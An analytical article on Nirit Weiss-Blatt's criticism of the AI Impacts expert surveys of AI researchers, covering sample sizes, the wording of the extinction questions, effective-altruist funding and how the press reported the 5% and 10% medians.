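# Nirit Weiss-Blatt's critique of the "Thousands of AI Authors" expert survey

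## The survey, its questions and its critic

In January 2024 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave about a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, argues that surveys of this kind ask questions framed around doom, are funded by effective altruism and are presented to the public as proof that experts are alarmed. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, attributes most of the criticism to "basic misunderstandings".

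### Weiss-Blatt, AI Impacts and effective altruism

Weiss-Blatt studies how the press covers technology. She wrote *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication*, a book on the backlash against large technology companies. She also publishes the newsletter *AI Panic* and contributes to the technology site Techdirt. Much of her writing on AI is press criticism. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, reviewed a documentary whose makers had interviewed several people who predict extinction, and complained that the film "absorbs the panic rather than investigates it". She has similar objections to the researcher surveys, which concern the sample, the sponsors and how journalists interpreted the numbers.

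AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and Grace has led every survey. Her co-authors on the 2023 edition include researchers at the University of Bonn and the University of Oxford. The Bonn ethics committee approved the work.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with the resources they have. Weiss-Blatt writes about the part of EA that funds work on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, comparably severe loss of humanity's prospects. In a December 2025 Techdirt post, Weiss-Blatt named two billionaires as typical funders of this field: Dustin Moskovitz, through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

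### The editions

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) has run four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with mostly identical questions. In 2016 and 2022 the organisers wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the team randomly divided the conferences' 2021 authors between its own survey and another group's. The team contacted about 4,271 of them and received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%. Weiss-Blatt's most detailed published analysis, a Techdirt article of April 2023, is about the 2022 edition, while several of the best-known objections to the 2023 edition came from other people.

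The 2023 edition was much larger. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that they collected about 21,800 names of authors who had published in 2022 at any of six venues: NeurIPS and ICML, as before, plus ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them. After 1,607 messages bounced or failed, 18,459 working addresses remained. Of the people at those addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. AI Impacts counted anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent.

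Before the main mailing, the team offered $50, or an equal donation to charity, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. It estimated that the survey took a median of about 16 minutes. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, to keep people from opting in or out because of their opinions. But the emails included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier editions, which recipients could use to find out more, so it is debatable how far the vague wording prevented this self-selection.

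The team posted the results as a preprint in January 2024 and revised it that April. The final paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in October 2025 in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which had also published the 2016 edition. It reports the 2022 and 2023 editions together and gives the same headline figures on extinction as the preprint. The team listed only Open Philanthropy as a funder in 2024 and added the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, which may simply reflect the journal version's wider coverage. Grace still described the 2024 edition's results as "coming soon" in the FAQ she wrote shortly after the journal paper appeared.

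### The wording of the four questions

AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in two places. The first was the outcomes question, which concerned the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) on humanity. The survey defined HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible outcomes. The best was "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The three in between were good on balance, roughly neutral and bad on balance.

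The extinction questions come near the end. AI Impacts introduced them in 2022 to find out what respondents had in mind when they gave probability to "extremely bad" outcomes. All of them ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and none of them tells the respondent to assume HLMI. They differ in cause and in period:

- The any-time version has "future AI advances" as the cause and sets no date.
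- The control version has "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause and also sets no date.
- The 100-year version repeats the any-time version and adds "within the next 100 years".

The outcomes question, the any-time version and the control version have the same wording in the 2023 paper as in the questionnaire that AI Impacts exported from its survey software in 2022. The 100-year version was new in 2023.

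These differences should change a careful person's answers. Someone who doubts that machines will ever do every task can give a lower probability on an extinction question because of that doubt, but has to set it aside for the outcomes question. Someone who worries mainly about people using AI to engineer a virus can count that under "future AI advances" but would struggle to count it under "inability to control". A catastrophe in 2300 counts in the any-time version but not in the 100-year one.

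None of the four questions is about extinction alone. The extinction questions also include disempowerment, which covers futures where people survive but have permanently lost power over their own affairs. In the outcomes question, extinction is only an example of something extremely bad. The responses therefore don't support a claim such as "researchers see a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone".

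### How respondents came to see different questions

AI Impacts had many more questions than anyone would answer in a quarter of an hour. The survey software therefore gave each respondent a random selection. In 2023 the main steps were these:

1. The software assigned each person one of two formats for all questions about timing. Half estimated how likely a milestone was by a given year. The other half estimated the year by which its chance would reach 10%, 50% or 90%.
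2. Each person then received either the question about when HLMI would be feasible or a parallel set of questions about the automation of occupations. The first route produced 1,714 usable answers and the second 774.
3. Next came one topic out of several. About half of all respondents (1,345) rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, among them deepfakes, economic inequality and authoritarian control.
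4. Everyone then received the outcomes question, the only one in the survey that nobody could skip.
5. After further blocks on other subjects, including four forecasts drawn from a list of 39 tasks, each person received one of the three extinction questions.

The last step randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the question, and no one saw more than one. The split was almost exactly a half, a quarter and a quarter, with 1,321 people answering the any-time version, 661 the control version and 655 the 100-year version. Fewer than a quarter of the 2,778 respondents answered the 100-year version because most of the others were given a different version, not because they declined to answer. Together, the three versions were answered by 2,637 people, or 95% of all respondents.

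Splitting respondents this way makes it possible to test whether wording affects the answers without asking anyone nearly the same question three times. Because the versions were assigned at random, each group should resemble the respondents as a whole, apart from sampling error, which is larger for smaller groups. Random assignment does not correct for any differences between the respondents and the 85% of researchers who did not respond.

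The 2022 edition had far fewer answers. AI Impacts asked only a subset of respondents an extinction question, and received 149 answers to the any-time version and 162 to the control version, compared with 559 to the outcomes question.

### The 2023 results

Much of the questionnaire concerns timing. Taken together, the respondents put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) being feasible by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 edition. The questionnaire also covers catastrophe.

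| Question (2023 edition) | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes question: "extremely bad", assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 37.8% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, any-time version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, 100-year version | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41.2% |

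The paper describes the figures in the last column inconsistently. In the text, Grace and colleagues write that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance of extinction or disempowerment, but they label their chart "10% or higher". The chart must be right, because the median answer to the control version was exactly 10%. At most half of that group can have answered above 10%, yet the reported share is 51.4%. Many people pick a round number like ten, so the error in the text makes the respondents sound more worried than they were.

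The means of the extinction questions are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. For the version with no time limit, the mean is 16.2% and the standard deviation is 23 percentage points. The outcomes question drew fewer extreme answers, although one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. Because the answers vary so widely, "the median researcher" fairly describes the middle of the group but does not represent a consensus.

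In the 2023 survey, respondents gave higher probabilities for the control version than for the any-time version. This is inconsistent, because a catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI is one kind of catastrophe that AI advances might cause, and it cannot be more probable than the whole class. The same reversal had appeared in 2022, when AI Impacts suggested two explanations. One was noise, since different people had answered each version. The other was the representativeness heuristic, a habit of judging a specific and fitting story likelier than the general case that contains it. Noise was a reasonable guess in 2022, with about 150 answers to each version, but it is a much less reasonable one for 2023. The two means are 3.2 points apart, roughly 2.7 times the standard error implied by the published group sizes and standard deviations. The wording probably influenced the answers,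 which survey researchers call a framing effect.

The outcomes question supports the same conclusion. It asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which should if anything raise the probability of disaster, yet their mean answer was lower than for any of the extinction questions. The format may explain some of this. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so every point they gave to catastrophe had to come from another outcome, whereas each extinction question asked for a single number. The medians vary less than the means, with three of the four at 5% and the fourth at 10%, and Grace and colleagues base their case mainly on this.

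Compared with 2022, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad result on the outcomes question fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. The means barely changed on the two extinction questions that AI Impacts asked in both years, moving from 15.7% to 16.2% for the any-time version and from 20.5% to 19.4% for the control version.

On the outcomes question, 68.3% of the same respondents gave more probability to good outcomes than to bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. About a third of all respondents were therefore optimists who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. They made up more than half of the 57.8% of respondents who gave it that much chance.

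## April 2023: her objections to the sample and the funders

The public argument over these surveys began before the 2023 edition existed. In April 2023, Weiss-Blatt attacked a claim about the 2022 edition, then spreading through talks, interviews and opinion pages, that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance of AI causing human extinction.

### How the claim spread

The Warp News writer Mathias Sundin wrote in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that people had repeated the claim since late 2022, but that it gained momentum when Tristan Harris made it the main argument of a popular talk. Harris, a critic of social media companies who had featured in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, gave the talk, *The AI Dilemma*, with Aza Raskin and shared the video on 13 April. They cited the survey three times and attributed the figure to half of "over 700 top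 academics and researchers". Harris also used the survey on his podcast, in an NBC interview and in a *New York Times* opinion piece with Raskin and the author Yuval Noah Harari. The physicist Max Tegmark also wrote in *Time* that half of the field put the risk of extinction from AI at 10% or more.

The claim has a basis in the 2022 survey, where the median answer to the control version of the extinction question was 10%, so about half of the people who answered it gave 10% or more. But AI Impacts had asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the speakers mentioned only extinction. The question had been answered by 162 people, rather than more than 700. As Sundin pointed out, the speakers had also chosen the question with the higher result, since the median for the any-time version was 5%.

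Weiss-Blatt read the anonymised answers AI Impacts had put online. She posted her objections on Twitter and then in the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, where she called the claim false and asked the *New York Times* and *Time* to print corrections. She blamed effective altruist organisations for both the survey and its misrepresentation in the media. The charge of misrepresentation is harder to support, because AI Impacts reported the 5% and 10% medians separately on its results page and did not write that half of AI researchers held any such view. However, it listed the *New York Times* piece among ten notable citations without correcting the wording.

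### Whether 162 answers are enough

Weiss-Blatt first pointed out that, of the 738 respondents, 149 (20%) answered the any-time version and 162 (22%) answered the control version. AI Impacts had published the medians on its results page without these counts, which readers needed. She then cited Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who had fact-checked the same claim and found that 81 people had answered 10% or higher. Weiss-Blatt wrote that it was "quite a stretch" to turn 81 people, some of them students, into half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members.

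She did not say which question the 81 people had answered, so a reader could easily take them as 11% of all 738 respondents. Sundin says they answered the control version, and the arithmetic supports him. The median answer to the any-time version was 5%, so at most 74 of the 149 people who answered it can have given more than 5%. The 81 must therefore be among the 162 people who answered the control version, and they make up exactly half of that group.

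Because of the random assignment, most of the other respondents never saw the question. Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it, so fewer than 180 people can have seen the control version. Sundin makes a related mistake when he gives the question a response rate of 4%, which is 162 divided by the 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted. That calculation counts people who never saw the question as if they had declined to answer it.

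A random sample of 162 is imprecise but usable. For a share of 50%, the standard error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 162, or 3.9 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 8 points either way. If everyone who stayed in the survey had answered the control version, the share giving 10% or more would probably have been between 42% and 58%, so "about half" is a fair description. When Grace published the result in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, she suggested that the two extinction questions might have different medians only because different people answered them and the median was "quite near the divide between 5% and 10%".

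Other answers support the estimate. In 2022, 559 people answered the outcomes question, which Weiss-Blatt's article leaves out, and 48% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, with a margin of error of about 4 points. In 2023, AI Impacts asked the control version of four times as many people as in 2022, and 51.4% of them answered 10% or more. A fluke in a small sample would probably not have reappeared in a larger one.

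The impression the same 559 answers give also depends heavily on which figure a speaker picks. Sundin counted 50 people (9%) who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more, and 110 (20%) who put the chance of an extremely good outcome that high. A quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

Grace's main defence on this point fits the 2022 edition less well than the 2023 one. In its FAQ, AI Impacts answers the charge that only a handful of people responded to the extinction-related questions by saying that 97% of respondents answered the outcomes question and 95% answered one of the extinction questions, but both figures are from 2023. In 2022, only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished the survey, and 179 did not answer the outcomes question. If all 179 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance, the share of respondents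 giving it at least 10% would fall from 48% to 36%. If all of them would have given it at least 10%, the share would rise to 61%. Neither extreme is likely, but people dropping out created more uncertainty in 2022 than the small sample that Weiss-Blatt criticised.

### From the respondents to "AI researchers"

The 162 people were assigned at random, so they can be treated as typical of the respondents who stayed in the survey. But *The AI Dilemma* made a claim about AI researchers in general, and several other steps narrowed that group down to those respondents.

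| Group in the 2022 edition | People | What determined membership |
|---|---|---|
| Authors contacted | about 4,271 | A 2021 paper at NeurIPS or ICML, then random allocation |
| Respondents | 738 | Their own decision to take part |
| Answered the control version | 162 | Staying in the survey, then random assignment |
| Gave 10% or more | 81 | Their opinion |

Weiss-Blatt is right that these numbers cannot support a claim about "half of all AI researchers", because the respondents were not a random sample of AI researchers. AI Impacts wrote to authors from two conferences, and 83% of them did not respond. The size of the field is not the problem, since a random sample of 162 is almost as precise for a population of 300,000 as for one of 3,000. An accurate claim would have been that about half of the respondents who received one particular question gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or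 a comparable loss of human power.

She wrongly calls the people AI Impacts contacted "attendees" of the two conferences. They were authors of accepted papers, which is a narrower group. Campaigners on the other side have made the same mistake. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, refers to "738 attendees" when it quotes the 48% figure from the outcomes question, though it correctly attributes the figure to respondents and not to the whole field.

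Authors at these conferences do include students, as Weiss-Blatt says. Leaving out newcomers would lower the level of concern in the 2023 data somewhat, but most of it would remain. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 59.0% among those with more than 1,000 citations and 56.3% among those with more than 10,000. Years of experience made more difference, with a share of 54.4% among people with at least five years in their field and 48.0% among those with at least twenty.

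AI Impacts answered the objection about two conferences by expanding to six venues in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that respondents from the added venues had similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML. Their detailed comparison covers timing forecasts, where the two groups' dates for high-level machine intelligence differ by about three months, so it is only indirect evidence about their views on extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not the Melanie Mitchell who counted the 81), complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the wider list still left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics.

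### The funders and the staff

Weiss-Blatt's other main objection is to who funds and runs the surveys. In the Techdirt article she noted that AI Impacts' fiscal sponsor was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's research group on the dangers of advanced AI. This meant that MIRI received and administered money earmarked for AI Impacts, which was not a separate charity. The funders she listed included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Effective Altruism Funds and the computing company Fathom Radiant, along with two earlier supporters, the Future of Life Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

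She focused most on the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. In June 2022 the fund pledged up to $250,000 for a rerun of the 2016 survey. AI Impacts first thanked it for funding the project, then changed the note to thank it for "encouraging" the project, because FTX had gone bankrupt and the money never came. Some concern about influence remains despite the bankruptcy, because the team ran the survey and published the results while it still expected the grant. But Bankman-Fried's fraud has no bearing on how AI researchers answered the questions.

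Weiss-Blatt also described AI Impacts' staff. Grace had worked at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and had written that AI "seems decently likely to literally destroy humanity". Zach Stein-Perlman called himself an "aspiring rationalist and effective altruist", and Ben Weinstein-Raun had spent years at MIRI. Weiss-Blatt saw "the same inherent bias" in AI Impacts researching AI safety as in the anti-vaccine activist Robert F. Kennedy Jr. researching vaccine safety.

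The objection applies to the 2023 edition too. "Thousands of AI Authors" lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders, and both were on her list. The journal version also thanks several dozen people for help with the research, including the donor Jaan Tallinn, and Tegmark, who had promoted the "half of AI researchers" claim in *Time*. It does not explain how either man helped. When *Scientific American* reported on the survey in January 2024, some researchers suggested that effective altruism had influenced the wording of the extinction questions. Weiss-Blatt's comments in that article were about the movement's power over AI policy. She said that "EA's reputation is deteriorating, and backlash is coming", but the article quotes no specific criticism from her of the new data.

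Grace agrees that it is reasonable to ask about funding. In the FAQ she says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any funder. She adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to paying respondents, which the team does to reduce bias in who takes part. She thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on that and then introduce bias to satisfy a donor. She told Scientific American that she had written "one of the best pieces on the counterarguments" to the view that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that opinions within AI Impacts varied more than people think.

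These replies work better against a charge of bending results for money than against Weiss-Blatt's charge of "inherent bias", which can exist without pressure from donors. People who already worry about extinction may naturally ask about it, and donors who share the worry may be inclined to fund the question. Easy funding could even be a sign of that shared outlook. Grace's article on counterarguments is better evidence because it shows that she knows the opposing case well, though it cannot show how she makes choices about a questionnaire.

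The comparison with Kennedy overlooks that AI Impacts collects other people's opinions and publishes both the questions and the anonymised answers. A biased team could still affect the results through the wording, the choice of whom to invite or the figures it emphasises, but outsiders can examine all of these. Weiss-Blatt examined the data, and her counts match those in the journal paper. AI Impacts also published results that a campaigner might have left out. On its 2022 results page, it reported that a quarter of respondents gave zero, and noted that a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues had found a median of 2% on a similar question, compared with its own 5%. The following year, it reported that the average probability of an extremely bad outcome had fallen.

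Affiliations could also have influenced who responded, if people who recognised the organisers' names were keener to take part. Grace tried several combinations of affiliations and logos in the 2022 invitations, including those of Oxford, MIRI and AI Impacts, and left them out of some invitations. All the logo combinations drew response rates of 8% or 9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time, but a strong effect would probably have been visible.

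The ties Weiss-Blatt lists are therefore a good reason to check the survey's method closely, but not evidence of any particular error in it. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited her wider research on who funds AI safety groups in November 2025 as evidence that donors had manufactured public distrust of AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". The same reasoning applies to a survey that those people pay for.

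### Peer review

Weiss-Blatt also wrote that the 2022 survey "lacks any serious statistical analysis" and that its absence from peer-reviewed journals was "not a coincidence". At the time, no journal had published the results, which AI Impacts had released on a web page with few details on method. Grace later called the team's 2022 blog post "terse" and accepted that its lack of detail may have caused some of the misunderstandings.

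The suggestion that the work could not pass review was weak even then. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* had published the 2016 edition in 2018, and most of the 2022 questions were identical to the earlier ones, so Grace argues that the method "had essentially been peer reviewed." That is true of the recruitment and most of the questionnaire, but not of the extinction questions, which AI Impacts added in 2022. The same journal's reviewers later saw those questions in the paper on the 2022 and 2023 editions, which the journal published in October 2025. The team also preregistered its analysis plan for the 2023 edition.

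Publication settles Weiss-Blatt's complaint about journals, although the reviewers missed an error in the final paper, which still describes answers of 10% or higher as "greater than 10%".

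## January 2024: the dispute over the questions and the headlines

AI Impacts posted the 2023 results in early January 2024, and news sites soon reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey had 2,778 respondents, up from 738, so critics could no longer easily call it small. They criticized the wording of its questions instead, and the most specific objections came from AI researchers rather than Weiss-Blatt.

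### Weiss-Blatt on the 2023 edition

Weiss-Blatt published much less criticism of this edition than of the 2022 one. When Scientific American covered the survey that January, she talked about effective altruism's influence rather than the questions. She said some people in AI were uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk, which they felt came at the expense of other issues.

On 7 February she was the guest on the podcast AI Inside. In their episode notes, *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*, Jason Howell and Jeff Jarvis (2024) list "Criticism of annual AI Impacts survey" among the topics and mention "questionable surveys" as one way that AI safety groups spread fear. So she was still criticising the series after the new results came out, but the notes don't set out her arguments.

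None of Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt posts between April 2023 and April 2026 is about the 2023 edition of the survey. She doesn't mention it in *2024*, her Techdirt review of that year's "AI panic", or in *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a later Freethink essay on how reporters cover the subject. Anyone testing the charge that its questions were framed around doom has to combine her objections to the 2022 wording with what other people said in 2024.

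### Vague wording and no time limit

In April 2023, Weiss-Blatt complained of "plenty of vague phrases" in the two extinction questions of the survey's 2022 edition. She was right that "disempowerment of the human species" was vague and that the questions gave no timeframe.

The 2023 survey added a version of the question with a 100-year limit, which answers the criticism about the timeframe. The median was 5% with or without the limit, and the mean was less than two percentage points lower with it, so the open-ended timeframe did not produce the 5%. Perhaps most respondents who fear a catastrophe expect it within a century, or perhaps they paid little attention to the date.

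AI Impacts still left "disempowerment" undefined in the 2023 survey. Grace explains in AI Impacts' FAQ that the team wanted to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. That is sensible to ask about, but two respondents can both answer 5% while one imagines everybody dead and the other imagines a comfortable population with no say in its own affairs.

### Assuming that HLMI will exist

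Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". His main example was questions that told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will one day exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

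The assumption is in the outcomes question and in some follow-up questions about how fast technology would advance after HLMI, but not in any of the three extinction questions. In the timing questions, respondents could say that HLMI would never arrive, and a few wrote "never" or "infinity", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years.

Dietterich's point affects how to read the outcomes question, because its answers are conditional on HLMI existing. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance of ever existing and thinks that, if it did, the chance of an extremely bad outcome would be 10%. The chance of HLMI leading to such an outcome is then 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. A journalist who left out the condition would double that researcher's estimate. But the assumption can't explain the 5% headline figure, since the any-time version produced the same figure without it. The outcomes question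 also offered as many good outcomes as bad ones.

Dietterich also complained more broadly that the survey focused on "How much should we worry?" and not on careful risk analysis. This fits some parts of the questionnaire well. Respondents rated eleven scenarios for concern, and the paper reports no matching list of possible benefits. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a high rating could mean that a scenario is likely, that it would be disastrous, or both, and a risk analysis would have to separate the two. In another block, respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and were then asked how important the problem was. Much of the rest of the questionnaire is about when AI will manage particular tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems, and the charge of doom framing hardly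 applies there. Dietterich himself said he liked some of the questions.

He has a point that almost any result would have sounded alarming. A median of zero would not have, but even a 1% chance of extinction would make a frightening headline. Grace comes close to agreeing. In a *New Scientist* passage excerpted by OODA Loop, a news and analysis site, she said that researchers' general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was "much more telling than the exact percentage risk".

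### No mechanism

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" this would happen. He also found the scenarios unclear about what the AI could do and when.

This criticism is fair for the any-time version, since "future AI advances" could mean anything. The control version gives a cause, people's inability to control AI, but doesn't specify how that would lead to disaster. The outcomes question specifies what the machines can do but not how they would cause harm.

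More detail would not necessarily have lowered the numbers, though. Of the three versions, the control version is the most specific about the cause, and it got the highest answers. A question about one detailed mechanism would also leave out every other route to the same result, so AI Impacts would have needed many questions to reach a total.

Van Erven's other worry was that talk of extinction serves as a "smokescreen" for "much more urgent issues". The answers themselves gave those issues plenty of weight. Among the people who rated the eleven scenarios, these shares thought that each deserved substantial or extreme concern:

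- 86% for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes
- 79% for the manipulation of public opinion on a large scale
- 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations
- 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses
- 71% for worsening economic inequality

Grace points out in the FAQ that this block came before the first mention of extinction, so half of the respondents had considered everyday risks by then. This is a good reply to the claim that the survey was only about extinction, but a weaker one to the charge of framing, because the other half saw no such list, and a list of eleven worries is not a neutral introduction to a question about how badly AI might turn out.

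### Grace's reasons for asking

Grace told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. She did not want the subject to crowd out everything else, but thought it should "definitely have at least one survey".

In the FAQ she gives two fuller reasons. The first is that people have often assumed or said that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. If that were true, the public could reasonably feel reassured, but a survey can show that it is false. The second is that governments deciding whether to hurry or restrict a technology already rely on guesses about the future, and she would rather they heard from many well-informed people than from whoever happens to be in the room.

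The first reason is stronger because it requires only that a large number of researchers take the risk seriously. The second also depends on their guesses being reasonably good, which Dietterich doubts. He said that most respondents were probably not doing a careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts did not ask them to back up their predictions. He wants funders to pay for research that assesses each risk and benefit. Grace also thinks that "urgent more dedicated analysis" is often a better response to the forecasts than acting on the exact numbers. They disagree mainly about whether a survey helps bring about that analysis or distracts from it.

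### How far the wording changed the answers

Weiss-Blatt had already raised the problem of framing effects in 2023. She quoted a podcast interviewer who asked Grace whether anyone should pay attention to the 2022 results, given how much the answers varied with the wording and with where respondents had studied. Grace replied that "things can be very noisy, and still some good evidence" if you average them together. Weiss-Blatt wrote that this was "not really" good evidence.

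In the 2023 edition AI Impacts again gave different wordings to randomly chosen groups, so the size of the effect is measurable.

| What differed | One wording | The other wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the catastrophe | "Future AI advances": median 5% | "Human inability to control" AI: median 10% |
| Time limit on the catastrophe | None: 47% answered 10% or more | 100 years: 41% answered 10% or more |
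| What machines can do better and more cheaply | Every task (HLMI): even odds by 2047 | Every occupation: even odds by 2116 |
| Format of the HLMI timing question | Give a probability for a set year: even odds in 34 years | Give a year for a set probability: even odds in 17 years |

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is the most striking. AI Impacts called the second milestone "full automation of labor" and defined it as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come very close. Yet the two forecasts are 69 years apart, down from 104 in 2022.

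Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answering the occupations question had to think first about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have forecast when employers would replace workers, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible.

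Zvi Mowshowitz, who is extremely concerned about extinction from AI, wrote that the contrast between 2047 and 2116 "makes no sense" in *AI Impacts Survey*, a newsletter post on the results. He advised readers to take 2047 as what researchers really think and to use 2116 only for comparison with other years' answers to the same question. He based this advice on his own view that 2047 is, if anything, late. Someone who expects slow progress could just as easily keep 2116 and discard 2047, and nothing in the survey would show which of them was right.

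Wording also seems to explain the reversal in the extinction questions, where the narrower question about control drew higher answers than the any-time question. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But random assignment should have given the two groups similar views, so some of these researchers would probably have contradicted themselves if AI Impacts had asked them both questions.

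Mowshowitz offers two explanations. People may have committed the conjunction fallacy by judging a specific story more likely than a general one, as AI Impacts had suggested in 2022. In that case, 10% is too high. Or the version that mentioned control may have reminded them of a danger they had not been thinking about, in which case 5% is too low. So the reversal shows that the answers are unreliable, but not that AI Impacts' wording exaggerated the risk.

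The jump from 5% to 10% also looks bigger than it is. Mowshowitz notes that almost nobody answers 7%, so a small shift in answers can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. In the any-time group, 47% of people answered 10% or more, which left the median at 5%. In the control group, 51.4% did, which put it at 10%. A difference of about four percentage points doubled the figure most readers see. Mowshowitz interpolates a "real" median of around 8% and recommends reporting a median of 5% to 10% and a mean of 9% to 19%, depending on the wording.

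Grace and colleagues accept in the paper that framing effects like these make even the combined answers to any one question "not an accurate guide to the answer". That largely concedes Weiss-Blatt's point about good evidence, if the evidence is supposed to be about the risk itself. As evidence of what respondents believe, the catastrophe answers are more reliable than the dates. On each of the four catastrophe questions, at least 38% of those asked gave a probability of 10% or more.

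### The headlines

Grace lists press coverage on the *Media* page of her website, and the headlines there shortened the result. *New Scientist* ran "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". *Nature Briefing* ran "There's a 5% risk that AI will wipe out humanity", without attributing the figure to anyone. Both left out disempowerment and presented the middle of a very wide range of answers as a single finding. *Vox* did better with a headline that described thousands of experts as "torn".

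Not every outlet used the number to alarm people. *Business Insider* wrote that there was "only a 5% chance", and IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) began with "Phew". IT Brew also called the 5% an "average estimate", but it was the median, and the mean for the same question was 16.2%.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* contains a subtler mistake, which is that it attaches the number from one question to the scenario from another. The article begins with a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". But 5% was the median for the question about AI advances in general, and the question about people being unable to control AI had a median of 10%.

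Mistakes continued after the first wave of coverage. In *TIME* that September, Pillay (2024) wrote that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". In the survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize such research more than it does now.

AI Impacts was partly responsible for the missing words. In the paper, Grace and colleagues titled the section on these questions "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" and used the phrase "the probability that AI causes human extinction" in their caption for the results. A reporter in a hurry would naturally copy that. The group was more careful on social media, writing "human extinction or similar" in a 4 January post that DailyAI reproduced.

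A headline on the critics' side also claimed more than its article supported. Scientific American called the article "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", but wrote underneath only that the survey "may have been biased". Nobody in the article shows that researchers are less concerned than AI Impacts reported.

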